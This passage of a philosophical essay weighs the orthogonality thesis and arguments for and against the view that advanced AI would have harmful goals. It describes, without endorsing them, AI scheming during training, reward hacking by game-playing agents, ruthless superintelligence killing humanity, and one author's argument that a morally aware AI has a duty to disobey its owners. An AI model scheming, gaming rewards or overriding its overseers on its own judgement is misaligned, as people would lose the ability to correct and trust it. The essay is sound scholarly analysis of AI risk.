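The formal argument separates what an agent believes from what it wants. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, denies that real minds divide so neatly. Her "obliqueness thesis" is that more intelligence tends to change an agent's goals but doesn't lead every agent to the same ones. On a graph, full independence would put intelligence and goals at right angles, while full convergence would put them on a single diagonal line. Taylor roughly guesses that the real relationship is only about 3 degrees off that diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what this number measures.

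One of her reasons is that goals refer to things in an agent's picture of the world, and intelligent agents revise that picture. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants to maximise the number of souls in heaven and then learns that heaven does not exist. It has to decide what, if anything, its old goal now means. Geraschenko raises a milder version of the problem on Arbital, asking whether a paperclip maximiser might broaden its idea of a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can attract sheets of paper.

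Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can be impossible to tell apart by observing someone's choices. Suppose one woman thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely tomorrow and cares equally about what happens in either case. Another thinks the chance of rain is two thirds, but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain. The second woman gives rain a weight of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as she gives sunshine, so the two women will always make the same choices. If nobody can separate beliefs from values, and beliefs depend on intelligence, it would be surprising if values did not depend on it at all.

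These are reasonable doubts about the no-extra-difficulty claim, but they are weaker objections to the claim that such minds are possible at all. Taylor thinks that something like a paperclip maximiser is probably possible. It is also unclear how often learning a new picture of the world changes anyone's goals. Physics students who learn that solid objects are mostly empty space still love their families. Obliqueness also gives no reason to expect that AI will be kind, because the changes it predicts need not favour human values. Taylor doubts that a superintelligence could share our current values.

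Some goals also require a minimum of intelligence. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* thinks this kills the thesis "stone-dead", because some goals do not fit into a world-model that is too simple. But Bostrom conceded such exceptions from the start, and they restrict only unintelligent agents.

### Would competition wear a trivial goal away?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts Taylor's point and adds, following the philosopher Nick Land, that the changes have a direction. A paperclip maximiser must keep translating "paperclip" into each new theory of physics, resist changes that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals whose only goal is to become more intelligent. All of this uses resources, so the maximiser might lose a close race.

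The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can do science and gather computing power for as long as that helps it make paperclips. The author accepts this, but doubts that such a machine's goal would survive long reflection and repeated surprises.

The essay doesn't estimate how large the handicap would be, and a small one might not matter much, judging by Christiano's model of a race between two projects. A machine devoted to intelligence would face a similar burden, because it would have to decide what counts as intelligence each time its understanding of minds changed. A commenter also doubts that the more intelligent side always wins. Ants do extremely well because they are closely adapted to their surroundings, and swarms of simple programs that copy themselves using few resources might outcompete a few highly intelligent ones.

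The author admits that the argument is weakest if a machine with a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, only has to win once. It could defeat its rivals and then prevent new ones from arising. The author replies that keeping that much power would demand more and more intelligence. That may be true, but the machine could want the intelligence only to protect its paperclips.

The essay lists findings that would count against it. One would be that increasingly capable models keep exactly the targets they were trained on, even when their understanding of the world changes a great deal. Another would be that agents devoted to intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments. Researchers could at least partly test both.

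### Does intelligence need values in order to work?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that an intelligence without values could not function. Living things must maintain themselves to survive, and natural selection has given them quick internal tests that detect danger in time to avoid it. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. These tests also direct the animal's attention to what matters.

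Heylighen thinks that without something similar, any intelligence would run into the frame problem, in which the possible consequences of an action multiply so quickly that no physical computer could evaluate them all. He imagines a shopper who judges products by 24 criteria. Even if a product could only pass or fail each one, there would be nearly 17 million combinations.

This is a good reason not to take the table of steel-mill plans literally, since a real planner has to ignore almost everything. But what it can safely ignore depends on its goal. A planner making paperclips has to consider the price of steel but not the colour of the mill's front door, and people paid by the aliens would work this out without loving paperclips. The frame problem is at least as hard for a machine whose goal is to help people. Heylighen himself stresses that human values are too complex for anyone to write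 down.

Heylighen thinks language models avoid the problem because they absorb human values, along with knowledge, from their training text. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. But he also says that they have no goals of their own and take their goals from users' prompts. If one model can work towards whatever goal a user types in, its intelligence doesn't seem to be tied to any particular goal. A user's task is not a final goal, so this doesn't prove the thesis, but it fits the thesis better than it fits his conclusion.

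### What a trained neural network changes

Someone who wanted the steel-mill machine to make beds instead of paperclips could replace U and leave everything else alone. A neural network has no separate part that holds its goal. It is a huge collection of numbers, which a training program adjusts little by little to improve the scores of the network's outputs. The scoring rule is part of the training program, and the finished network need not contain it. If the network ends up with any goals, they depend on the same numbers as its knowledge does.

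The formal argument changes U and keeps everything else fixed, but we don't know how to do that to a neural network. Developers who want to change a network's goals usually have to train it further, which may also affect what it knows and how well it reasons. Some goals may be much easier to train than others, or may appear as side effects. Only experiments can show whether the no-extra-difficulty claim is true for neural networks.

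The argument from Gandhi's pill becomes weaker too. It depends on the agent having a definite goal and judging any proposed change by that goal. A network with a jumble of inclinations might have no clear standard for refusing a change.

The claim of bare possibility still holds, because it requires only one suitable design for each goal, and that design need not be a neural network. It could also include a network as one part. If the network accurately predicted the results of plans, a short program could run it on each plan and score the predicted results with any U. This is the oracle argument again, with the goal now specified outside the network.

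The absence of a slot for goals in a neural network doesn't make kind goals more likely. If developers cannot simply write a goal into a network, that applies to benevolence as much as to making paperclips. On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses "value loadability" for the claim that at least one practical way of building advanced AI would let people choose its goals freely. The orthogonality thesis does not imply this claim, which could be true because of some other method even if neural networks don't allow it.

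In his draft, Armstrong expected the thesis to become less informative as people learned how to build AI. He wrote that it would "likely have pretty much collapsed" by the time people were about to build the first human-level systems. An AI with any goal would still be possible in theory, but by then developers would know enough to expect particular goals, either the ones they wanted or specific mistakes.

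## Would a sufficiently intelligent mind discover morality and act on it?

A superintelligence might discover moral truths and act on them, but nobody has shown that it would have to. The claim that it would have to is the main philosophical argument against even the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. If the claim is right, no mind above a certain level of intelligence can have harmful goals.

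### The argument and its defenders

The argument has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes. This is moral realism.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover which moral claims are true.
3. A mind that knows what is right is motivated to do it, strongly enough to act.

If all three are true, a superintelligence would do what is right. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but grants that, if true, it would defeat much of his case for taking the paperclip maximiser seriously.

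In 2023 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended the argument in *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*. He begins with Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. A fully rational person, he says, would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is and start caring about pain on Tuesdays. He argues that a machine millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and change its goal.

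He supports this with a comparison to mathematics. A machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that there can be no married bachelors. We learn such things by reasoning rather than observation, and he thinks a machine that can discover them can discover moral facts the same way. He also points to our own history. Evolution built us to breed, but it did so partly by giving us a general ability to reason, and we used that ability to work out that some possible goals are irrational. Training might do the same for a machine.

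He is not certain of any of this. He gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true, and he puts the chance that AI ends humanity at about 8%.

The view still has defenders. The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, also compares morality with mathematics. If a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial each prove a theorem correctly, they reach the same result. If moral truths are real in the same sense, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values. She does not claim this is certain, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions.

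The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis makes a bolder claim in *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* (2026), a newsletter for general readers. He writes that if reason can discover moral truths, cruelty and domination become "errors you abandon under reflection". But he allows that a brilliant paperclip maximiser may be possible in principle, and says good behaviour in AI is not automatic. He is therefore arguing about what is likely, and does not reject the weak form.

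### How many philosophers accept the premises?

The last premise is a strong version of motivational internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings at least some motivation to act on it. Externalists think someone could sincerely judge that stealing is wrong and still feel no reluctance to steal.

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, between 7% and 41% of them hold both views. The figure would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated, but it is probably lower because, according to Dung, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

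The survey shows that each premise is respectable but that only a minority of philosophers accept both, even without the further claim that a machine would discover the right morality. The share of philosophers who believe a premise should not be read as the probability that it is true.

Bentham's Bulldog puts the probability of moral realism at about 85%, then raises it to 92.5% with a wager. He argues that if realism is false, nothing matters, so we can set aside half of the remaining 15%. This is a mistake, because a wager can be a reason to ignore some possibilities when we decide what to do, but it does not make them less likely. If there are no moral truths, a machine will not find any, whatever we find it useful to assume. One of his readers also objects that a person can deny that morality is objective and still want humanity to survive.

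Without the wager, his numbers imply a joint probability of about 59% for the other two premises if realism is true (50% divided by 85%, assuming the thesis can fail only in this way). That is high, given that both premises are open to serious doubt.

Another reader compares morality to geometry. Euclid's assumption about parallel lines once seemed too obvious to question, until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. An intelligent being that began from different moral assumptions might likewise build a coherent system that condemned much of what we call good. The comparison also weakens the analogy with theorems, because a proof establishes what follows from the axioms, not which axioms to start from. A realist will answer that some moral starting points are true and others false, but then has to explain how a machine would find out which are true.

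### Understanding a moral claim without accepting it

A superintelligence would understand human morality at least as well as we do, since it would have every cognitive ability we have. But Häggström distinguishes being able to consider whether a claim is true from being able to conclude that it is. Everyone can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that it is, because the claim is false. Greater intelligence would therefore lead a machine to accept "killing is wrong" only if that claim is true in a sense that holds for every mind.

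We could avoid this difficulty by giving the claim a meaning that any machine can check. For example, it could mean that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. A machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go could accept both statements as facts. But, as Häggström points out, it might reply that it cares about Go, not the Ten Commandments.

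Bentham's Bulldog noted in 2023 that GPT-4, then one of the leading models, could discuss morality as coherently as it discussed anything else. This is good evidence that a machine can understand moral claims, but much weaker evidence that it accepts them.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. In that case, developers could not easily remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Railton cites research on cognitive deficits in psychopaths, although the overall correlation between psychopathy and intelligence is tiny. Dung observes that even if Railton is right, an immoral superintelligence would be unlikely, not impossible, which is consistent with the weak form of the thesis. He also denies that moral sensitivity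 is the same as a moral goal, since a con artist, for example, has to be very sensitive to what upsets people.

Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts, and even if they motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be a perfect planner and still lack whatever separate faculty is needed to grasp them. Parfit's man may lack this faculty despite his skill at planning.

Bentham's Bulldog finds this arbitrary, arguing that we have no more reason to expect a machine that is rational only about means than one that reasons well about everything except black holes. But a planner with false beliefs about black holes or calculus will sometimes make wrong predictions that cause its plans to fail, and training and experience can correct those beliefs. It need not mispredict anything just because it has no beliefs about what is truly right. To deal with people, it has to know what they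 consider wrong and what they will do about it, which are facts about people. Training and experience would therefore teach a machine about human moral opinion as well as mathematics, but it is not clear that they would teach it moral truth.

This removes one of the main reasons to be confident that the machine would find the moral truths. The machine might still find them, since humans may have discovered some without needing them for prediction.

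Bentham's Bulldog also argues that imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves nothing, because we can equally imagine someone who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which they reject. He is right that imagination is a poor guide to what is possible. But he adds that a few smart creationists exist, which shows that an intelligent mind can miss even a well-supported truth. He would have to say that a far more intelligent mind could not miss such a truth.

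A machine might also be unable to see why pleasure matters because it has never felt any. He replies that a machine powerful enough to destroy the world might well be conscious. If it were not, he says, it might work out the value of pleasure without feeling it, or try to become conscious to find out, as we might try a new experience if aliens told us it was the best thing in the universe. The last answer works only if the machine already wants to know what is good. We would try the aliens' experience because we are curious about what is worth having, but a paperclip maximiser would try to become conscious only if it expected that to produce more paperclips.

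### Is a moral motive strong enough?

Suppose the machine accepts that killing people is wrong. Ordinary internalism implies that it has some motivation not to kill them, but the argument requires that motivation to be stronger than the machine's other motives.

Häggström mentions a heap of 10^17 paperclips, which would be the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Suppose a machine could make such a heap only by killing all 8 billion people, and that its moral beliefs lead it to value each life as much as ten million paperclips. In total, it values our lives at 8 × 10^16 paperclips, which is less than the heap, so it kills everyone. It would spare us only if it valued each life at more than 12.5 million paperclips. Ordinary internalism implies only that it values each life at more than zero.

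Bostrom argues that even if Hume was wrong and beliefs alone can motivate action, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs.

Bentham's Bulldog answers that developers cannot write desires directly into an AI, but can only train it and see what develops. This is true of present methods, but it is no reason to think that training could not produce an overriding desire by accident. He also thinks that reflection would dissolve such a desire. In his example, someone obsessed with paperclips who felt pleasure for the first time would realise that pleasure was more worth having than paperclips, just as people have overcome instinctive disgust that they came to see as a poor guide to right and wrong.

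People do overcome instincts in this way, but usually because they also care about something else, such as fairness or other people's suffering. A commenter on the essay describes a child who steals without realising that it hurts anyone. The child may stop once he learns that it does, while a psychopath who learns the same fact may carry on. If the commenter is right, moral knowledge improves those who already have some moral goals, and it might do nothing for a machine that has none.

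Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument requires. Some think that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Others think that moral judgements always provide some motivation, but that other motives can outweigh it. Dung points out that, on either view, a superintelligence could make moral judgements without acting on them.

Sekatskaya says that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to act on it. We can blame people for doing wrong only because they were able to break the moral rules. She also writes that if there were objective moral truths, an AI that was a true agent would disagree with human values only where those values were mistaken. That claim is too strong given her own view of obligation, because such an AI could also know what is right and choose not to do it.

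Bentham's Bulldog blames human failings on weakness of will, which he thinks a fully rational AI would not have. In a later essay, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he writes that people often keep doing things they have come to believe are wrong. He expects that most people would not care much if a superintelligent AI told them that wild animal suffering was a huge problem.

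Fin Moorhouse and his colleague, the philosopher William MacAskill, are cautious for similar reasons. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they say they think it is unlikely that most people with power will both come to an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to pursue it, even if superintelligent machines are available to advise them.

If people can know what is right and not care, the argument that a superintelligence would act morally depends on it being rational in a fuller sense than people are, so that it responds correctly to every reason, including moral ones. Perhaps any agent that did so would be good. But the skill at planning that makes a machine dangerous does not obviously bring that kind of rationality with it.

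Bostrom also replies that it may be possible to build a system that is extremely good at finding ways to reach a goal but has nothing like human beliefs and desires. A principle about how moral beliefs produce desires would not apply to such a system. This reply is hard to assess because nobody knows how different from a human mind a highly intelligent system could be. But anyone who thinks that every superintelligence must be moral has to rule out such systems too.

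### Does internalism say anything about what a machine will do?

Dung thinks that the objection fails even if the strongest version of internalism is true, because it rests on a misreading of internalism. Internalism is a claim about which states of mind count as moral judgements, not a prediction of how a mind will behave after studying ethics.

Philosophers usually test internalism with the amoralist, who understands moral theory perfectly, writes excellent papers on ethics and gives other people good moral advice, but is not moved by any of it. Internalists accept that someone could be like this, but deny that she really judges anything to be wrong. On their view, she may use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, or she may never have fully mastered the concept, but either way what she lacks has nothing to do with intelligence.

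We can now replace the amoralist with a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows this, and implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement. "This is not comforting," Dung remarks. Counting a moral judgement as sincere only if it motivates does not change how the machine behaves, just as a football club would not raise attendance by defining a true fan as someone who attends every match.

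His reply is convincing against anyone who treats internalism as a claim about what words mean. On that reading, the argument's second premise fails, because a machine could be superintelligent without ever making a genuine moral judgement. The reply is less effective against Bentham's Bulldog, who claims that a sufficiently rational agent would actually come to care. That is a claim about minds, so it needs evidence that the meaning of "moral judgement" cannot provide.

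Dung also thinks that defenders of the argument confuse abilities with goals. The orthogonality thesis allows that a superintelligence might be better than any human at answering "What ought I to do?" It might be able to reconsider its final goals and still have no motive to change them, just as Gandhi has no motive to take the pill.

One difficulty is that people seem to revise their final goals. Dung suggests that our true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. This seems strained, because most of what people live for is not a basic drive. His other suggestion, that intelligence and goals might be connected in humans but not in machines, is better.

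To support that suggestion, he points to reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts a system to score as high as possible. Developers can train a system to become very good at earning points under almost any scoring rule. Some game-playing systems have ended up moving in circles to collect points instead of playing as intended, and their skill did not lead them to a more sensible aim.

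This is suggestive, but a trained network does not necessarily end up with the scoring rule as its goal. Dung also leaves open whether every scoring rule could produce a system that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. He says that to refute the thesis, someone would have to show that a mind cannot have or learn certain abilities without certain final goals. Even if someone showed this, the required goals might not be kind.

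### Are there two kinds of intelligence in the argument for risk?

Müller and Cannon raise a similar objection. They argue that the usual argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise about losing control refers to general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis refers to instrumental intelligence. General intelligence, they argue, includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having.

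Müller and Cannon's main example is a vastly improved Go program. In the usual stories of disaster, this program realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But apparently it never realises that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that killing people is bad. They call this limit on its insight arbitrary.

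They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who decides which battles matter and may choose to lose one to win the war. They think a machine could threaten humanity only if it could step back from its immediate task as the general does, and that such a machine could step back from its final goal too. But their general never asks whether the war is worth winning. She keeps changing her plans to serve one fixed aim, so she seems to be a good example of instrumental intelligence.

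Häggström makes the same point about the Go program in his reply. The program can consider the thoughts on both lists. The thoughts about bribes and off switches help it predict which actions lead to more wins, but the thought that killing is bad does not. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", that thought is false whenever killing makes no difference to winning. The line between the lists is therefore not arbitrary. Häggström cannot think of any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal, so he sees no need for a second kind, and both premises can use the instrumental sense of "intelligence".

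Müller and Cannon list four ways a superintelligence might keep pursuing a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able but unwilling to, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Häggström rejects the first and last options outright, because a superintelligence could certainly reflect on its goals and because whatever it acts on is its goal. He says it is uncertain how often it would reflect, but that it would rarely change its mind because it would judge any new goal by its current one.

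The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not recognise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had making paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He later admitted that this answer is partly circular. It assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which a moral realist may deny.

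Müller and Cannon also consider ways to repair the risk argument. Its supporters could say that no goal is really better than another. Müller and Cannon reply that human extinction would then be a "risk" only by one person's ethics, and nobody could discuss whose ethics was right. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts moral realism, yet says he discusses ethical questions almost every day. Supporters could instead say that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon accept that this is possible but think it needs a proper defence. Dung's later paper is largely an attempt to provide one.

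Häggström seems right that both premises can use the instrumental sense of "intelligence", since an AI could escape human control through skill at planning alone. So the charge of ambiguity fails, and the objection then rests only on the argument from moral realism.

He does not claim to have refuted that argument. He thinks we should give the Moral Realism Tall Order a probability above zero and below one, so it reduces the risk from AI without removing it. For example, someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10% would lower her estimate to 8% if she gave the Tall Order a 20% chance and assumed it would make AI perfectly safe.

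He also describes an intermediate possibility, which he credits to Armstrong. A superintelligence that revises its goals might settle on any of several final goals, depending on the goals it started with. Developers could then not choose its final goal freely, but they could try to give it initial goals close to a good final one.

### A moral machine might not be safe for people

Even a superintelligence that did what was right might not be perfectly safe, because doing what was right might not be good for us.

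Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least suffering, no matter who feels them. Häggström recounts a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which a machine acts on this theory. The machine would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the machine would replace us.

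Bostrom suggests a compromise in which hedonium fills almost the whole accessible universe but humans and animals keep the Milky Way, only about one galaxy in a hundred billion. But a machine that always did what hedonistic utilitarianism required would convert even the Milky Way into hedonium. We could get the compromise only if we could choose the machine's values, which would be impossible if every superintelligence converged on the true morality.

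Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that the end of humanity would be ethically best, though they do not endorse that view and note that humanity might end without anyone being harmed. They think that if this end were best, we should probably not call it a risk. Dung says that we probably ought not to resist in that case, and Bentham's Bulldog said in 2023 that if it is objectively good to kill us, we should be killed.

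They may be right about what we ought to do, but someone who asks whether AI is safe usually wants to know whether people will survive it, not whether their deaths would be justified. Bentham's Bulldog suggested that anyone who was 99% sure of human extinction, and who found his argument plausible, should lower their estimate to about 50%. This is correct only if a moral machine would certainly spare us.

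People could also lose control of an AI that acted on a less extreme moral theory. Sekatskaya argues that if an AI discovered that its instructions conflicted with objective morality, it would have a duty to disobey. She expects one such conflict to be over the AI's own status, because an AI that knew it was a moral agent would reject orders to act as a mere tool. Such an AI might behave admirably, but its owners could not rely on it to follow their instructions.

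Most moral theories that people take seriously condemn killing everyone, so a machine that acted on any of those would be much safer than one that cared only about paperclips. The danger is that we do not know which theory is true, and the theories differ enormously in what they recommend. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example from population ethics. On the total view, a population is better the more total welfare it contains. On the critical-level view, adding a happy person is an improvement only if her welfare is above a certain level. The ideal world on the critical-level view might have about 1% of the value it could have had on the total view, and the ideal world on the total view might be worse than nothing on the critical-level view.

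He now wants people eventually to hand most important decisions to AIs that reflect on morality, but only if there is strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming and they have first proved themselves on less important decisions. Checking for scheming would be unnecessary if intelligence guaranteed good goals, but he gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true, so his caution makes sense.

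Bentham's Bulldog also considers people who would dislike what such AIs discovered. Philosophers distinguish caring about particular things, such as one's family or a forest, from caring about the good, whatever it turns out to be. A machine that cared about us in particular would have a reason to protect us whatever the true morality was, while one that cared only about doing what is right would protect us only if morality required it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we should follow the moral truth even if it conflicts with what we want. As a safeguard, he proposes that humans keep the solar system and let the AIs decide about the rest of space.

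## What would make harmful goals the likely outcome?

Harmful goals would be likely if training usually fails to give an AI the goals its developers intend, the goals it gets instead are mostly dangerous, and nothing else about its training makes it kind. None of these conditions follows from the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a capable AI could have harmful goals.

### Three further premises

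Anyone who defends the default-danger claim, that AI built with present methods will probably have harmful goals, needs three premises:

1. Training does not fix an AI's goals precisely.
2. Most goals that miss the target are dangerous in a very capable AI, because of instrumental convergence.
3. The methods that produce great capability do not also produce kindness.

The first premise is that training may not distinguish between goals that produce similar behaviour. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot when customers leave satisfied. The chatbot might acquire the goal of satisfying customers, getting high ratings, or ending conversations without a complaint. In training, all three goals lead to much the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour only when the system faces an unfamiliar situation or gains the power to produce ratings in some other way.

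In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith describes the worry that AI systems might end up with a mix of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards in training, and that those drives might have catastrophic effects in more powerful systems.

The third premise is easy to overlook. Parents cannot set their children's goals precisely either, but few children become murderers, because something in human development makes most of them care about other people. If training had a similar tendency, it could be imprecise and still usually produce a kind machine.

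Someone can find every premise likely and still reject the conclusion. If she gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 70% each, it is only 34%. (This ignores other ways an AI could get harmful goals, such as a developer who wants it to have them.)

### The argument from evolution

The best-known case for the default-danger claim is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. According to a critique of the book, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), its thesis is that future AIs trained with methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours, and that once they are more powerful than we are, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

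Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to natural selection. Selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it did not make people want descendants above everything else. It gave them a taste for sugar and sex, and people now drink diet soda and use contraception. If training works similarly, rewarding an AI for one thing may leave it wanting something else.

Even this example is disputed. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue on LessWrong, one participant argues that humans are hugely successful by evolution's standard. He gives them a score of more than 10,000, compared with 1 for a typical species of great ape. The other replies that people obviously do not try to spread their genes as widely as they could, and that many know this and don't care.

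The number of humans and what humans want are different measures of how well evolution succeeded. What humans want matters more for the default-danger claim, because a very powerful AI would do what it wanted. Evolution failed to make us care about our genes, so the human case supports the first premise. But it counts somewhat against the third, because evolution did make most of us care about other people. Unlike evolution, developers can also choose what an AI learns from, notice bad behaviour, and train the system again.

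Barnett and colleagues complain that the book offers extended metaphors instead of a theory that data could refute. They have a stake in the dispute because they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose work, according to its critics, will destroy the world. Still, their complaint has some force, because a single analogy can show how training might go wrong but can't justify near-certainty that it will.

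The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris is more favourable. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he thinks the book's first two parts are the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but that the book leaves out counterarguments he considers critical. In particular, he expects the world to change in important ways before anyone builds superintelligence, and some of those changes could affect whether people survive it.

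### Byrnes's argument from capability

Steven Byrnes (2026) gives a more detailed argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies. The essay is a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who calls this expectation strange. Byrnes agrees, and accepts that he needs a positive reason for it.

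Byrnes starts with a superintelligence that could found innovative companies and run them for years, or invent new sciences, without human help. It could not do this by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

One factor is what Byrnes calls consequentialism. The AI has goals for what should happen and searches for actions that will achieve them, as the steel-mill machine does when it compares plans. Systems trained by reinforcement learning work roughly the same way, because the algorithms look for whatever scores highest, by any means available. Byrnes says that anyone who built such algorithms in the 2010s learned from experience how ruthless they are.

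They also turn mild objectives into extreme ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make the human as likely as possible to be happy, perhaps by forcibly drugging him, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows how to prevent this.

The other explanation is imitation. A language model learns to predict human writing in pretraining, the first stage of its training. It can then produce what a skilled person would probably have written. Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their abilities this way. He accepts that they are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't.

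The optimist points out that humans and language models are the only minds we have seen, and almost none of them are ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes replies that humans are consequentialists, but evolution gave us social instincts that make us care about each other, and programmers don't know how to build an equivalent. He says language models are nice because they imitate us, but he thinks imitation alone cannot take a system far beyond human knowledge.

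He therefore sees two possible futures. Language models may keep relying on imitation, in which case they will never become superintelligent and someone will eventually build superintelligence with another kind of AI. Or someone may find a way to push language models far past their training data, which he thinks is possible only by making them full consequentialists. He expects the first future, but says that both lead to ruthless AI. In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, he writes that, in terms of safety, the AI he worries about is more like the game-playing program MuZero than like a language model.

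The weak step in this argument is the move from searching for effective actions to being ruthless. Human inventors also search for effective actions, and Byrnes credits our consequentialism with language, science and industry. An agent whose aims include other people's welfare can plan as hard as any other without being a sociopath. His conclusion therefore depends on developers being unable to give an AI such aims. The history of reinforcement learning is limited evidence about that, because a program that pursues only its score in a video game has never had a chance to learn concern for anyone.

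### Both cases are conditional

Byrnes, Yudkowsky and Soares do not assert the strong form, that no highly intelligent agent is benevolent. When the optimist accuses him of treating sociopathy as the true nature of intelligence, Byrnes replies that such questions are "above my pay grade" and that he is discussing particular algorithms. He says he would be happy, in principle, for a ruthless consequentialist to rule the universe if it were creating a wonderful future for everyone, but he thinks trying to build one would be extremely dangerous.

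His prediction applies "by default", which he defines as the absence of techniques that nobody has invented yet. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is also about AI trained with methods like today's. If the strong form were true, there would be no missing techniques to discover.

This use of "default" also makes their claim bolder than it may seem. Byrnes's default includes every safety technique that developers already have, so he claims that AI will not be safe even if they use all of them. If AI would be harmful when developers made no effort but harmless when they applied what they now know, it would not be safe by default in the strict sense, but Byrnes, Yudkowsky and Soares would also be wrong.

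### Counting possible goals

People often support the default-danger claim with a counting argument, which holds that vastly more possible goals would be bad for us than good for us, so an AI's goals will probably be bad. The question-and-answer page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book comes close to this argument when it explains that an AI might not pursue what developers trained it to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training."

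Carlsmith used a version of the argument in a report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so it can pursue its own later. An honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will behave well in training regardless. This means there are "more" possible schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

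Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They show that it would also prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic.

One example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of rules that fit all 992 training problems has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those rules give wrong answers to most other problems. Such networks learn to solve problems outside their training set, even though a counting argument implies that they would learn one of the bad rules.

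Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that a network can fit its training data and still fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this, and those networks were right less than 53% of the time on new data, in a task where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time, so training is clearly not a random draw from all the networks that fit the data.

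The chance that an AI has harmful goals depends on how likely training is to produce each possible goal, so counting the harmful ones is not enough. Suppose there are a million harmful goals and one benevolent goal. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of a benevolent AI is about one in a million. But if training is four million times as likely to produce the benevolent goal as any particular harmful one, the chance is 4 million out of 5 million, or 80%.

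Counting also depends on how we describe the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is one third if we pick both ends of the line at random on the circle, one half if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and one quarter if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Picking a line "at random" has no definite meaning until we say how it is chosen, and the same is true of picking an AI's goals at random.

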